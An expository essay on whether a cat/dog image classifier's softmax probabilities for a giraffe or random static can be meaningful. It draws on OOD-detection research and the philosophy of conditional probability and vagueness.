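# What a classifier should output for inputs far outside its training distribution, and whether such outputs can be meaningful

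## What a classifier computes, and which inputs fall outside its training distribution

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers make one by feeding labelled pictures to a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog", every training picture was a photograph of one or the other, and someone then feeds in a photograph of a giraffe. The classifier returns two probabilities, say 12% for cat and 88% for dog. It cannot return "giraffe", because the word is not on its list, and it does not return an error message. Researchers disagree about whether such numbers are wrong, vague or meaningless.

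Images from outside the training distribution turn up wherever users supply the pictures. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total:

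p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / [exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog)]

and likewise for cat. Say a photograph of a spaniel produces logits of 1.2 for cat and 3.2 for dog. The exponentials are 3.32 and 24.53, they add up to 27.85, and the classifier returns 12% and 88%. Because softmax divides by the total, the two numbers add up to one for any picture whatsoever.

Suppose the giraffe produces logits of −3 and −1, both far lower than the spaniel's, as they might well be for an animal that resembles neither class. The exponentials are 0.05 and 0.37, and the classifier again returns 12% and 88%. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the output. If the overall level of the logits indicated that the picture was unusual, softmax removes that information.

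*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, meaning that a model trained on cats and dogs is designed as if no other classes exist. An ordinary classifier uses softmax, which makes the probabilities sum to one. A designer can instead give each label its own independent probability, so that the probabilities for cat and dog can both be low.

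Training chooses the weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one labelled picture, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The spaniel at 88% dog costs 0.13; had its label been "cat", it would have cost 2.13. Averaged over a very large training set, the loss approaches

L = ∫ p(x) Σ_y p(y|x) · [−log q(y|x)] dx

Here p(x) describes how often a picture x comes up in training, p(y|x) is the true probability of each label y given that picture under the process that generates the data, and q(y|x) is the network's output. For pictures that come up in training, the loss is lowest when q(y|x) equals p(y|x), which is the main reason for reading softmax outputs as probabilities.

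For the giraffe, p(x) is zero or nearly zero, and it multiplies everything after it, so the network could return 88% dog, 50%, or 1% with little or no effect on the loss. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, offer this as a simple explanation for confident mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, because the loss leaves the output "unregulated and unstable" where there are no training pictures. The output for the giraffe still isn't random. The same weights process every picture, so fitting them to the cats and dogs also determines the output for the giraffe, which nothing in training checks.

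### A new breed, a cartoon, a giraffe and static

The training distribution, p(x, y), is the process that produced the training pictures and their labels. Its support is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Both terms refer to the process rather than the training files, so a photograph of a labrador that the network has never processed can still come from the training distribution.

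An input can fall outside the training distribution in different ways. Examples are a photograph of a dog whose breed was missing from the training set, a cartoon dog when all the training pictures were photographs, the giraffe, and static with every pixel set to a random colour.

The correct label for both the new breed and the cartoon is "dog". Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but their correct labels don't. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) describes it as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. This assumes that p(y|x) has a value for pictures that never occur in training, which is disputed. The giraffe belongs to an unseen class, one absent from the list of labels, and static belongs to no class.

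Li and Hoiem call a picture unfamiliar if it comes from a different distribution than the training pictures but the labels still apply to it. They exclude pictures that none of the labels fit, such as one of a pizza. To test a network on unfamiliar pictures, they trained it to tell dogs from cats using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and kept 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds out of training. The network mislabeled 1.6% of new photographs of the breeds it had trained on and 9.5% of photographs of the other breeds. Its average cross-entropy was 0.053 on the first group and 0.423 on the second.

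Nobody can run that test on pizzas or giraffes. The error rate on a thousand giraffes is 100% whatever the network returns, since both available labels are false. The cross-entropy can't be computed, because it requires the probability of the correct label and the output has no such entry. The network's answers about unfamiliar dogs may be worse, but they can still be scored because one of the labels is correct.

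### The dispute over "out-of-distribution"

Inputs from outside the training distribution are usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had never defined the term exactly. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue that no universal definition exists and identify problems with each of the obvious candidates.

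In the most literal sense, an input is outside the training distribution when it lies outside the distribution's support. This definition fails if the camera adds a little Gaussian noise to every pixel, because every possible picture, including giraffes and static, then has positive density, and none lies outside the support. A usable definition therefore has to include inputs that the training distribution would *almost* never produce, and it needs a threshold for "almost never."

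Henning and colleagues warn that a density threshold, though it seems the natural repair, can admit inputs from regions where the data never fall. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) illustrates this with a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance away. In 1,000 dimensions, the shell is about 32 standard deviations from the centre, and the density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of roughly e^500. A density threshold that accepts ordinary samples must therefore also accept the centre, where no sample will ever appear. In information theory, the shell is called the typical set, but Henning and colleagues point out that a criterion based on it could judge only sets of inputs, not a single picture.

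Another candidate starts from the idea that images occupy a thin curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Static lies off this surface, but as Henning and colleagues object, so does a good photograph of a cat with a slight speckle on it, which few people would call foreign. A sharp photograph of a giraffe, meanwhile, is as natural an image as any, so it lies on the surface.

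How far an input is from the training data depends on how distance is measured. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes near out-of-distribution (near-OOD) pictures, which show new classes in a familiar style, from far-OOD pictures, which also differ in style. A giraffe photographed in daylight is near-OOD on that account. Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 categories of photographs in ImageNet too diverse to separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the foreign datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is sensible for a benchmark but circular as a definition. Geometry gives no natural boundary either. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) cite a result that even ordinary test images fall outside the convex hull of the training images, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They conclude that only the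 training images are unambiguously inside the distribution.

Most researchers call an input OOD if its true label is not one of the classes the classifier can output, a convention that Yang and colleagues describe as mainstream. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise the dog. Valdenegro-Toro, however, counts dog breeds missing from the training data as OOD. Yang and colleagues also accept a stricter rule for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse any input that departs from its training data.

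| Picture | Does "cat" or "dog" apply? | Would the training process produce it? | Is it a natural photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of an unseen breed | Yes | No, if the process covers only the listed breeds | Yes |
| Cartoon dog | Yes | No | No |
| Giraffe | No | No, or almost never | Yes |
| Static | No | No, or almost never | No |

The cartoon dog is awkward even for the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose. They call a distribution OOD if, for any share below 100%, some set of picture–label pairs contains more than that share of the distribution but an arbitrarily small share of the training distribution. Giraffes labelled "giraffe" meet this definition. Cartoon dogs labelled "dog" also meet it if the training process never produces cartoons, yet the label convention, which Zhang and colleagues also follow, classes them as in-distribution.

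Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, respond by replacing the training distribution with an intended distribution, which covers the pictures the classifier is meant to handle. In their example, a classifier separates sitting birds from flying birds. Its training pictures show the sitting birds in trees, but users would expect it to handle a bird sitting on snow, so that picture counts as inside the distribution. Pictures too blurry or dark to label easily count as outside. This seems the most candid of the proposals because it explicitly makes the boundary depend on the classifier's purpose, which nobody could work out from the training pictures alone.

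Even when a classifier's purpose is fixed, whether an input is outside the distribution can be a matter of degree. Guérin and colleagues brightened in steps the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the pictures left the distribution. Guérin and colleagues prefer to drop this question and ask only whether the network's prediction is wrong. They grant that unseen classes are better defined than the other cases. The giraffe is about as clear an example as possible, because every definition based on labels or purpose puts it outside the distribution.

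Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, worry that this ambiguity will lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their results hold only for one kind. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) supports this concern. It uses unseen classes selected by hand, avoiding other changes to the images where possible, and finds that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to the unseen classes they are supposed to detect.

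### Measuring uncertainty and detection

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two labels, it ranges from zero, when one label has all the probability, to one bit, when each has half. The 12% and 88% above have an entropy of 0.53 bits.

A classifier can spread probability across classes for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the true conditional distribution is known. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Researchers usually measure it by how much plausible models disagree, and more data reduces it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on photographs of 100 dogs and one cat, which would fail on many cats until it was trained on more cats. Entropy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since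 a cat-dog classifier can assign 50/50 probabilities to both a blurred cat and a giraffe.

A detector turns some such quantity into a score of foreignness and rejects inputs above a threshold. Its AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more foreign than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. At an FPR@95 of 30%, a detector that lets through 95 of every 100 cats and dogs also lets through 30 of every 100 giraffes. (Zhang and colleagues count the other way round, with OOD inputs as the positives, so figures from different papers do not always compare.)

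A high AUROC does not rule out failures on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and used entropy to tell the two apart. The AUROC was 0.97, but some clothing images still had very low entropy.

Three questions remain about the giraffe picture. Would any pair of probabilities for "cat" and "dog" be correct, and what would make it correct? What do existing methods return for such a picture? What should a classifier return when all its labels are false?

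## Whether a correct class probability exists outside the training data

Textbooks usually give the probability of a label given a picture as a ratio:

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

The probability of the label y given a picture x is how often the training process produces x with the label y, divided by how often it produces x at all. If a picture comes up 40 times in a million draws and has the label "dog" in 30 of them, the ratio is 0.75. If the process never produces giraffes, both counts are 0 for a giraffe picture, and the ratio is 0/0. This is undefined, because 0/0 would have to be the number c for which c × 0 = 0, and every number satisfies that equation. On this argument, no answer about the giraffe is correct, and 88% dog is neither better nor worse than 1%.

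### A world with three pictures

Suppose that only three pictures exist, and that two models agree about the first two.

| Picture | Share of training draws | Label in training | Model A: p(dog) | Model B: p(dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.5 | Always "cat" | 10% | 10% |
| Dog photo | 0.5 | Always "dog" | 90% | 90% |
| Giraffe photo | 0 | None | 88% | 1% |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 90% on the cat and on the dog, for a loss of 0.105 each time. The expected loss of either model is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.105 + 0 × (the loss on the giraffe) = 0.105, so the training objective does not favor A over B.

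If a giraffe photo has probability 0 under the training distribution, that distribution does not define a true value of p(dog|giraffe) for training to find. Suppose the distribution consists of a cat photo labelled "cat" and a dog photo labelled "dog", each with probability 0.5. One person believes that p(dog|giraffe) is 1, and another believes that it is 0. To calculate how often the giraffe photo appears with each label, both multiply by p(giraffe) = 0, so both get 0. They agree on the probability of every combination of photo and label, so no amount of data from the distribution could settle their disagreement.

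D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, accept this conclusion, writing that the ground truth p(y|x) is "only defined within the support" of p(x). They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the process that generates the data, exists only within that support. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink with more data, but plausible models may still disagree about inputs outside the support even after infinitely many training examples. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for this disagreement, but they keep it for lack of a better one.

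### What the general theory determines

The ratio has a problem with cats too. If pixel values can vary continuously, any one exact photograph has probability zero, however ordinary its subject. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms of 1933 are the standard ones, had a more general definition for such cases. It accepts a function p(y|x) as the conditional probability if, for every suitable set A of pictures,

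∫_A p(y|x) dP(x) = P(the picture is in A and the label is y)

The only requirement on the function's values at individual pictures is that they give the right totals over sets of pictures. As Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities*, a survey of the philosophy and mathematics, changing the function on a set of total probability zero changes none of these totals, so the altered function also satisfies the definition. Two functions that satisfy it can differ only on such a set, but that set may be the one that matters. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) applies this to machine learning and concludes that the conditional can take arbitrary values wherever the training inputs have probability zero.

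Requiring p(y|x) to vary continuously fixes its value at an ordinary cat photograph, even though that single photograph has probability zero. The slightly different cat photographs around it together have positive probability. Two continuous functions that differ at the photograph would also differ nearby, so they would give different totals for cats and dogs. Continuity does not fix the value at a giraffe photograph outside the support, because its neighbours are also outside the support. One continuous function can give 100% dog there and another 0%, and both can still give the right totals.

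This has caused trouble for theorists who try to bound a classifier's error when conditions change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes a standard bound that uses the average gap between two labelling functions, one for the training conditions and one for the new conditions. Suppose half of the new pictures are giraffes, the annotators there label every giraffe "dog", and the two functions agree on cats and dogs. The average gap over the new pictures is then 0.5 × |f(giraffe) − 1|, where f(giraffe) is the training function's value of p(dog) for a giraffe. Since that value is arbitrary, the gap can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming, roughly, that whatever can turn up later could also have turned up in the training data, which rules out cases like the giraffes. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate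 and Concept Shifts* lists versions of this assumption from several fields: absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and overlap in importance sampling.

### Whether giraffes really have probability zero

The argument that p(dog|giraffe) is undefined because it equals 0/0 holds only if giraffe pictures have a probability of exactly zero, which is rarely true of real image collections. Suppose one picture in a million is a giraffe included by mistake, and the annotators had to label every picture "cat" or "dog". If they labeled 70% of these giraffes "dog", then p(dog|giraffe) is defined and equals 0.7.

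That value is hard to estimate from training data. A million training pictures contain one giraffe on average, and with independent draws there is a 37% chance that they contain none. One giraffe labelled "dog" is compatible with almost any rate. Estimating 70% to within ten percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence, takes about 80 giraffes and so about 80 million pictures. Training also does little to correct a wrong value. Returning 1% instead of 70% adds an average of 2.6 to the network's loss on each giraffe, but only 0.0000026 to its loss averaged over all the pictures.

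The calculation also treats all giraffe pictures as interchangeable. The same photograph rarely appears twice, so the 70% describes a group of pictures that somebody has decided to count together. People group cat pictures too, but they have thousands of examples to check whether that grouping works.

Camera noise gives the giraffe a positive density in another way, and the resulting value is well defined but useless. Take the three-picture world again and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the cat and dog photos. Bayes' theorem then gives

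p(dog|x) / p(cat|x) = exp[(distance from x to the cat photo² − distance from x to the dog photo²) / 2σ²]

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Let each run from 0 to 1, and let σ be 0.01. Suppose the giraffe's squared distance is 10,000 from the cat photo and 9,990 from the dog photo, a difference of 0.1%. The ratio is then e^50,000, so the correct probability of "dog" is practically 100%. This correctly answers which photo the noise turned into a giraffe, assuming it was one of them, but few people who ask about a giraffe want to know that. A positive density ensures that a correct probability exists, but its value may depend on an incidental detail of how the pictures were made.

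Some researchers add the foreign inputs deliberately. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, assume one joint distribution that covers both the pictures for the task and everything else. The probability of a label is then a weighted average:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) p(in|x) + p(y|x, out) p(out|x)

Here "in" means that the picture came from the task and "out" that it came from elsewhere. Meinke and Hein concede that a label distribution for outside pictures may seem strange at first. They set it to equal probabilities because such pictures typically have no relation to the task. If the network returns 88% dog and the picture is equally likely to have come from either source, the average is 69%. If the picture certainly came from outside, it is 50%. The giraffe thus has a definite value in their model because they supplied one. (Whether equal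 probabilities are the right choice is a separate matter.)

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses a similar mixture but describes the part for inputs outside the training data as something the model has no knowledge of, which suggests that there is a distribution to be known. The example is a chatbot for weather questions that receives a question about something else. But the paper also says that such questions usually have no meaningful match among the chatbot's labels. Unless someone specifies how these questions get their labels, it is hard to see what the unknown distribution would describe.

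*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that, at least in social settings, researchers should stop assuming that a true distribution produced their data and that learning aims at a true p(y|x). The paper accepts the assumption as a useful idealisation for stable devices such as roulette wheels. Pet photographs that people choose to take and post online look more like a social setting. If so, whether the rate of giraffes is zero or one in a million is partly the modeller's decision, because it depends on which websites and years count as part of the process. This weakens the claim that cat photographs have an exact correct class probability, and it gives no reason to think that giraffe photographs have one.

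### Conditional probability without the ratio

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, rejects the other premise, that the ratio defines conditional probability and so no conditional probability exists where the ratio is undefined. People had the idea of one thing being likely given another long before anyone wrote the ratio formula, and Hájek argues that the formula is an inadequate analysis of that idea. Suppose a point falls at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that it falls on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero and the ratio is 0/0.

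In another of Hájek's examples, closer to the giraffe case, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. We can say this without knowing who Joe is or how likely he is to toss the coin, and there may be no such probability. Similarly, one might ask how likely the label "dog" is, given a giraffe picture, without any view on how often giraffe pictures turn up. Hájek proposes to take conditional probability as the basic notion and define ordinary probability from it. The ratio then constrains conditional probabilities only when it can be computed.

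If Hájek is right, the 0/0 alone does not show that the giraffe has no correct probability. But in both examples, the symmetry of the sphere or the fairness of the coin determines the answer. The training distribution has no comparable feature that favours "cat" or "dog" for giraffes.

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out a system in which conditional probability is basic, but its axioms don't always determine the probability of a class given an input that has probability 0. Easwaran describes a case with two statements, A with probability 1/2 and B with probability 0. Let A be "the label is dog" and B be "the picture is a giraffe". As long as B can occur with either label, cat or dog, Popper's axioms allow p(A|B) to be any number from 0 to 1. They also allow B to be what later writers call abnormal, which means that everything has probability 1 given B, including both "the label is cat"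 and "the label is dog".

John Kemeny proved in 1955 that, with a finite number of statements, Popper's system amounts to a list of probability distributions in order of priority. The training distribution goes at the top. Below it one might put a distribution in which every picture is a giraffe and 30% of them are labeled "dog". To find p(dog|giraffe), one goes down the list to the first distribution that contains giraffes and takes the ordinary ratio there, which gives 0.3. But the training distribution doesn't constrain the one below it, so somebody else could choose 90% instead of 30%. Popper's system allows p(dog|giraffe) to have a value, but neither the system nor the training distribution determines what it is.

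When the training distribution contains no giraffes, the probability of "dog" given a giraffe can approach different limits, depending on how giraffes are labeled as their share shrinks to zero. Suppose a small share ε of the training data is giraffes and 30% of them are labeled "dog". The probability is then 0.3ε/ε = 0.3, however small ε becomes. If 90% are labeled "dog", it stays at 0.9. Both series of distributions approach the same giraffe-free distribution, so that distribution doesn't determine the limit. Hájek notes the same problem on the sphere, where a series of ever-thinner strips around the equator gives the western hemisphere a probability above 1/2 if each strip is wider in the west.

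The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox is the classic form of this problem. It concerns a random point on the Earth's surface that is known to lie on a particular circle through both poles. The probability that the point is within 30 degrees of a pole depends on the coordinate grid used to describe the circle. If the circle is one of the lines of longitude, the probability is 13%. Lines of longitude crowd together at the poles, and a conditional probability that is the same for every such line must match the share of the Earth's area within 30 degrees of a pole, which is 13%. If the grid is redrawn with its poles on the old equator so that the circle is still a line of longitude, the probability of being within 30 degrees of an original pole becomes 50%. If the circle is the equator of yet another grid, and so one of its lines of latitude, the probability is 1/3, which is the share of the circle's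 length within 30 degrees of an original pole.

Easwaran concludes that a probability conditional on an event of probability zero depends on the set of alternatives the event came from, and argues that the design of a scientific experiment supplies this set. Myrvold concludes in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013) that such probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

Easwaran also separates conditions that have probability zero but might still occur, such as a point landing on the equator, from conditions already ruled out. Hájek holds that even after a coin has landed heads, the probability of tails given tails is 1. Easwaran sees no clear meaning in this probability, because nobody updates beliefs, tests a hypothesis or makes a decision on a condition they have already excluded. If engineers define the training process as one that yields only cats and dogs, the definition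 rules out giraffes rather than only giving them probability zero. Someone taking photos for the classifier has not ruled out giraffes, so a question about giraffes needs a different distribution from the one that produced the training data.

### Three meanings of p(y|x)

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same symbol for different kinds of class probability. It can stand for a frequency under the training process, a frequency under a labelling procedure that someone applies to new pictures, or a rational degree of belief.

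**A frequency under the training process** is the share of giraffe pictures that the process labels "dog". The training loss uses this meaning of probability. If the process never produces giraffe pictures, even in an endless run, the share is undefined, so the 0/0 argument is correct for this meaning. If the process produces some, the share depends on the annotators' habits and on how the pictures are filtered.

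A picture of a giraffe can have a label frequency under a specified labelling procedure. If 1,000 annotators see the picture and must press "cat" or "dog", and 640 press "dog", the frequency of "dog" is 64%. The experimenter chose the picture, so nobody needs to know how often giraffes turn up by chance. Easwaran makes a related point about experiments in general, that the set-up is a background to the probabilities and doesn't need a probability of its own.

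With such a procedure, the network's output can be scored. An output of 88% dog has an expected cross-entropy of 0.85 against these annotators, and the best possible output, 64%, has 0.65. The score measures how well the network predicts which buttons people press, which may not be what its users want to know. The correct probability also depends on the details of the procedure. If the annotators have a third button for "neither", nearly all of them will presumably press it, and the share for "dog" will drop to almost zero. If the people who built the training set discarded every picture that showed neither animal, their procedure gives the giraffe no label.

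The intended distribution of Kaur and colleagues provides only part of what is needed to define a correct class probability. Its support is strictly larger than that of the training distribution, so it can include pictures of giraffes if the designer wants them. But it is a distribution over pictures only, so someone still has to specify how the new pictures get their labels.

**A rational degree of belief** is how confident someone should be in a label, given the training data and their prior beliefs. It is defined for the giraffe if those prior beliefs cover giraffes. The cat and dog examples, however many there are, change that belief only if the prior connects their labels to the giraffe's, for instance if the person expects annotators who call every hoofless animal a dog to be careless about hooves as well. Henning and colleagues give the corresponding formula for neural networks, which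 averages the outputs of all plausible networks and so returns a number for any input. Outside the data, that number depends mainly on the prior over networks.

Whether such a belief can be correct depends on an old dispute. Some philosophers hold that a given body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief, which would make one number for the giraffe correct for everyone with the same evidence. Others hold that reasonable people can start from different priors, so one may say 70% and another 20% without either being mistaken. Hájek adds that a rational person may have no degree of belief at all about some matters, and sees no reason to make them form one.

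If a class probability expresses a belief, the belief could be about which button an annotator will press or about what the animal is. Someone who recognises the giraffe should give almost no probability to its being either a cat or a dog. A softmax classifier with only those two labels cannot output this, because its probabilities must sum to one. Whether the label is vague for such an animal is a separate question.

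If the training process never produces giraffes, it defines no correct class probability for one. A fully specified labelling procedure does define one. If the probability is a degree of belief, whether a correct value exists depends on the prior. A researcher who compares a network's 88% with "the true p(y|x)" of a giraffe therefore needs to say which kind of probability they mean. Only the frequency under the training process is arguably what the network was trained to match.

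### Why covariate shift is different

Statisticians routinely make predictions about inputs that differ from their data by adding the assumption behind covariate shift, that p(y|x) stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. This practice is consistent with the argument above because the assumption doesn't come from the data.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) explicitly assumes that the distribution of labels at each input is the same in the original and new data. It also gives a weaker form of the assumption, which requires only that the average label at each input be the same. With two labels coded as 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the average is the probability of "dog", so the two forms are equivalent. In the paper's setting, only the original inputs have labels, so nobody can check the assumption from the data that the method uses.

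The assumption is most useful where the two sets of inputs overlap. Suppose night photographs make up 1% of the training set but 50% of the photographs in use. Each night photograph in training can then count 50 times as much (50%/1%), and each daytime photograph about half as much. These weights are the density ratio, which *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* calls a central quantity in the study of covariate shift. If cartoons appear in use but make up 0% of the training set, their ratio would require dividing by zero, and there are no cartoon examples to reweight.

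Taken literally, the assumption places no constraint on cartoons. It requires p(dog|x) to be the same in training and in use, but the training value is arbitrary wherever the training distribution gives no probability, so one can always choose it to match. People who apply the assumption to a cartoon dog evidently mean something stronger, that the same rule labels both photographs and cartoons by the animal they show. That rule comes from knowing what "cat" and "dog" mean, and it gives the cartoon a correct label whatever the training data contain. Li and Hoiem relied on the same kind of knowledge when they scored their network on breeds it had never trained on, since everybody already agreed that those breeds were dogs.

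Work on predicting outside the support assumes that such a rule exists. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) defines the task as keeping predictive power on inputs where the training density is zero, which makes sense only if those inputs have correct answers. A network may still be unable to find those answers, because many rules agree on every photograph and differ on cartoons. One rule might use the animal's outline and another its fur texture, and the photographs alone do not determine which is right.

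*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes further assumptions that would be enough to determine the correct label for some inputs outside the training data. It splits each picture into a part that determines the label and a part that can change without affecting it. For a cartoon dog, these might be the kind of animal and the drawing style. The cartoon can then be given the label of training pictures that show the same kind of animal. This works only if the picture keeps enough information about the animal when the style changes, and it gets harder the further the style is from anything in training. It doesn't work for a photograph of a giraffe if no training picture shows one, because there is no label to copy, even though the style is familiar.

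## Whether the class of an unseen animal is unknown, vague or missing

People may be unable to label a picture "cat" or "dog" for several reasons, but in every case a softmax classifier returns a probability for each class. An output of 70% for "dog" makes sense for a blurred photograph, but whether it makes sense for a giraffe depends on why neither label can be assigned.

### Ignorance, ambiguity, vagueness and inapplicability

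In a case of ignorance, exactly one label is correct and the picture contains enough information to determine which, but the viewer lacks the knowledge to identify it. For example, a photograph of a basenji might puzzle someone who has never heard of the breed, but a better-informed person could tell from the same photograph that it shows a dog.

An ambiguous picture fits more than one label. It may be too blurred to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, or it may show both. The blurred animal has only one true label, which its owner could supply but nobody could work out from the pixels. If the picture shows both animals, both labels are true, and the difficulty is that the question allows only one answer.

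A vague word has no settled boundary in some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Some of these are relative, meaning that one method leaves them open but another might not. Others are absolute, meaning that no possible method of inquiry could settle them. The blurred photograph is at most a relative borderline case, since someone could settle the matter by visiting the animal. The offspring of a dog and a wolf is plausibly an absolute borderline case of "dog". A genetic test could measure its wolf ancestry precisely, but wouldn't show how much wolf ancestry stops an animal from being a dog. In 1902, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits of language rather than to ignorance of the facts.

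In a case of inapplicability, every label on the list is clearly false, as "cat" and "dog" are for a giraffe. The problem is that the question has a false presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains that "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three. "Jones lives in none of them" is a corrective answer, which most theorists don't count as a direct answer to the question. Similarly, "Is this a cat or a dog?" presupposes that the input shows one or the other, which is false for both a giraffe and static.

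The differences would show up in the output if each label had its own independent probability.

| Picture | Which labels are true? | What would settle it? | Ideal separate probabilities (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | "Dog" | Knowing more about dogs | 0%, 100% |
| Blurred cat or dog | One of them | Information from outside the picture | 50%, 50% |
| Cat beside a dog | Both | Permission to give two labels | 100%, 100% |
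| Dog–wolf hybrid | Unsettled | Nothing, short of redefining "dog" | 0% for cat, disputed for dog |
| Giraffe or static | Neither | Nothing remains to settle | 0%, 0% |

Softmax can return the pairs for the basenji and the blur, but it can't give both classes 100% or both 0%. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, faced this limit when they compared networks with people. They showed 30 people 820 images, of which 100 were ordinary handwritten digits and 720 were each synthesised so that two networks would classify it as different digits. The people rated each digit separately, from 0% to 100% on a five-point scale, and could give zero to all ten. To make the comparison fair, Golan and colleagues replaced the networks' softmax with a separate output for each digit.

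Researchers often treat these conditions as one. For a bird classifier, Kaur and colleagues count as OOD both a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bird too blurred to make out, although only the bird has a correct label.

One could argue that the giraffe's class really is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that absolute borderline cases tend to arise with unfamiliar things, because people leave their criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. "The same person" could mean the same body or the same memories, and either meaning fits past usage because nobody has met a case in which one person has another's memories. The giraffe is in much the same position if we go by the training labels. They might all fit a rule that every long-snouted animal is a dog, but they might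 also fit a rule that every animal without a dog's paws is a cat. If the training labels alone determined what "dog" means, the giraffe would be a borderline case.

But the labellers were using English words, and neither word applies to a giraffe, so the giraffe's class is missing rather than vague. The data don't determine which rule the labellers had in mind. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* describes a similar uncertainty about how to interpret what people try to communicate through data, and contrasts it with the usual view of uncertainty as the expected distance from a true answer.

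People can also extend a class by deciding that it includes more animals. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built a test set called ImageNet-Far in which zebras count as "horse" and ibexes and gazelles count as "deer". An ibex is a wild goat, so counting it as a deer was a decision about how to use the label. Such decisions give every picture in the set a correct label, so a network can be right or wrong about an ibex. Another team could decide differently, and nobody has to make such a decision about giraffes.

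### The case that "70% dog" is empty

When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it either rains or doesn't, and anyone can count how often it rains over many such days. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, who understood probabilities as degrees of belief that a person would bet on, held that an event can have a probability only if something could settle whether it happened. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) quotes him as requiring that the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event "have been fixed in advance". For the blurred photograph, the owner's word can settle whether the label is right. For the giraffe, the argument is that nothing could ever favour "dog" over "cat", so there is no truth for the classifier's 70% to match.

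A classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "cat" can't be calibrated on giraffes. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the pictures to which it gives 70% for "dog" are dogs. If 1,000 giraffe photographs all get 70% dog and 30% cat, the outputs are off by 70 and 30 percentage points, or 100 in total, because none of the photographs shows a dog or a cat. Any other split is also off by 100 in total, since the outputs add up to 100% and the true shares are both zero. Rescaling the logits can't change that.

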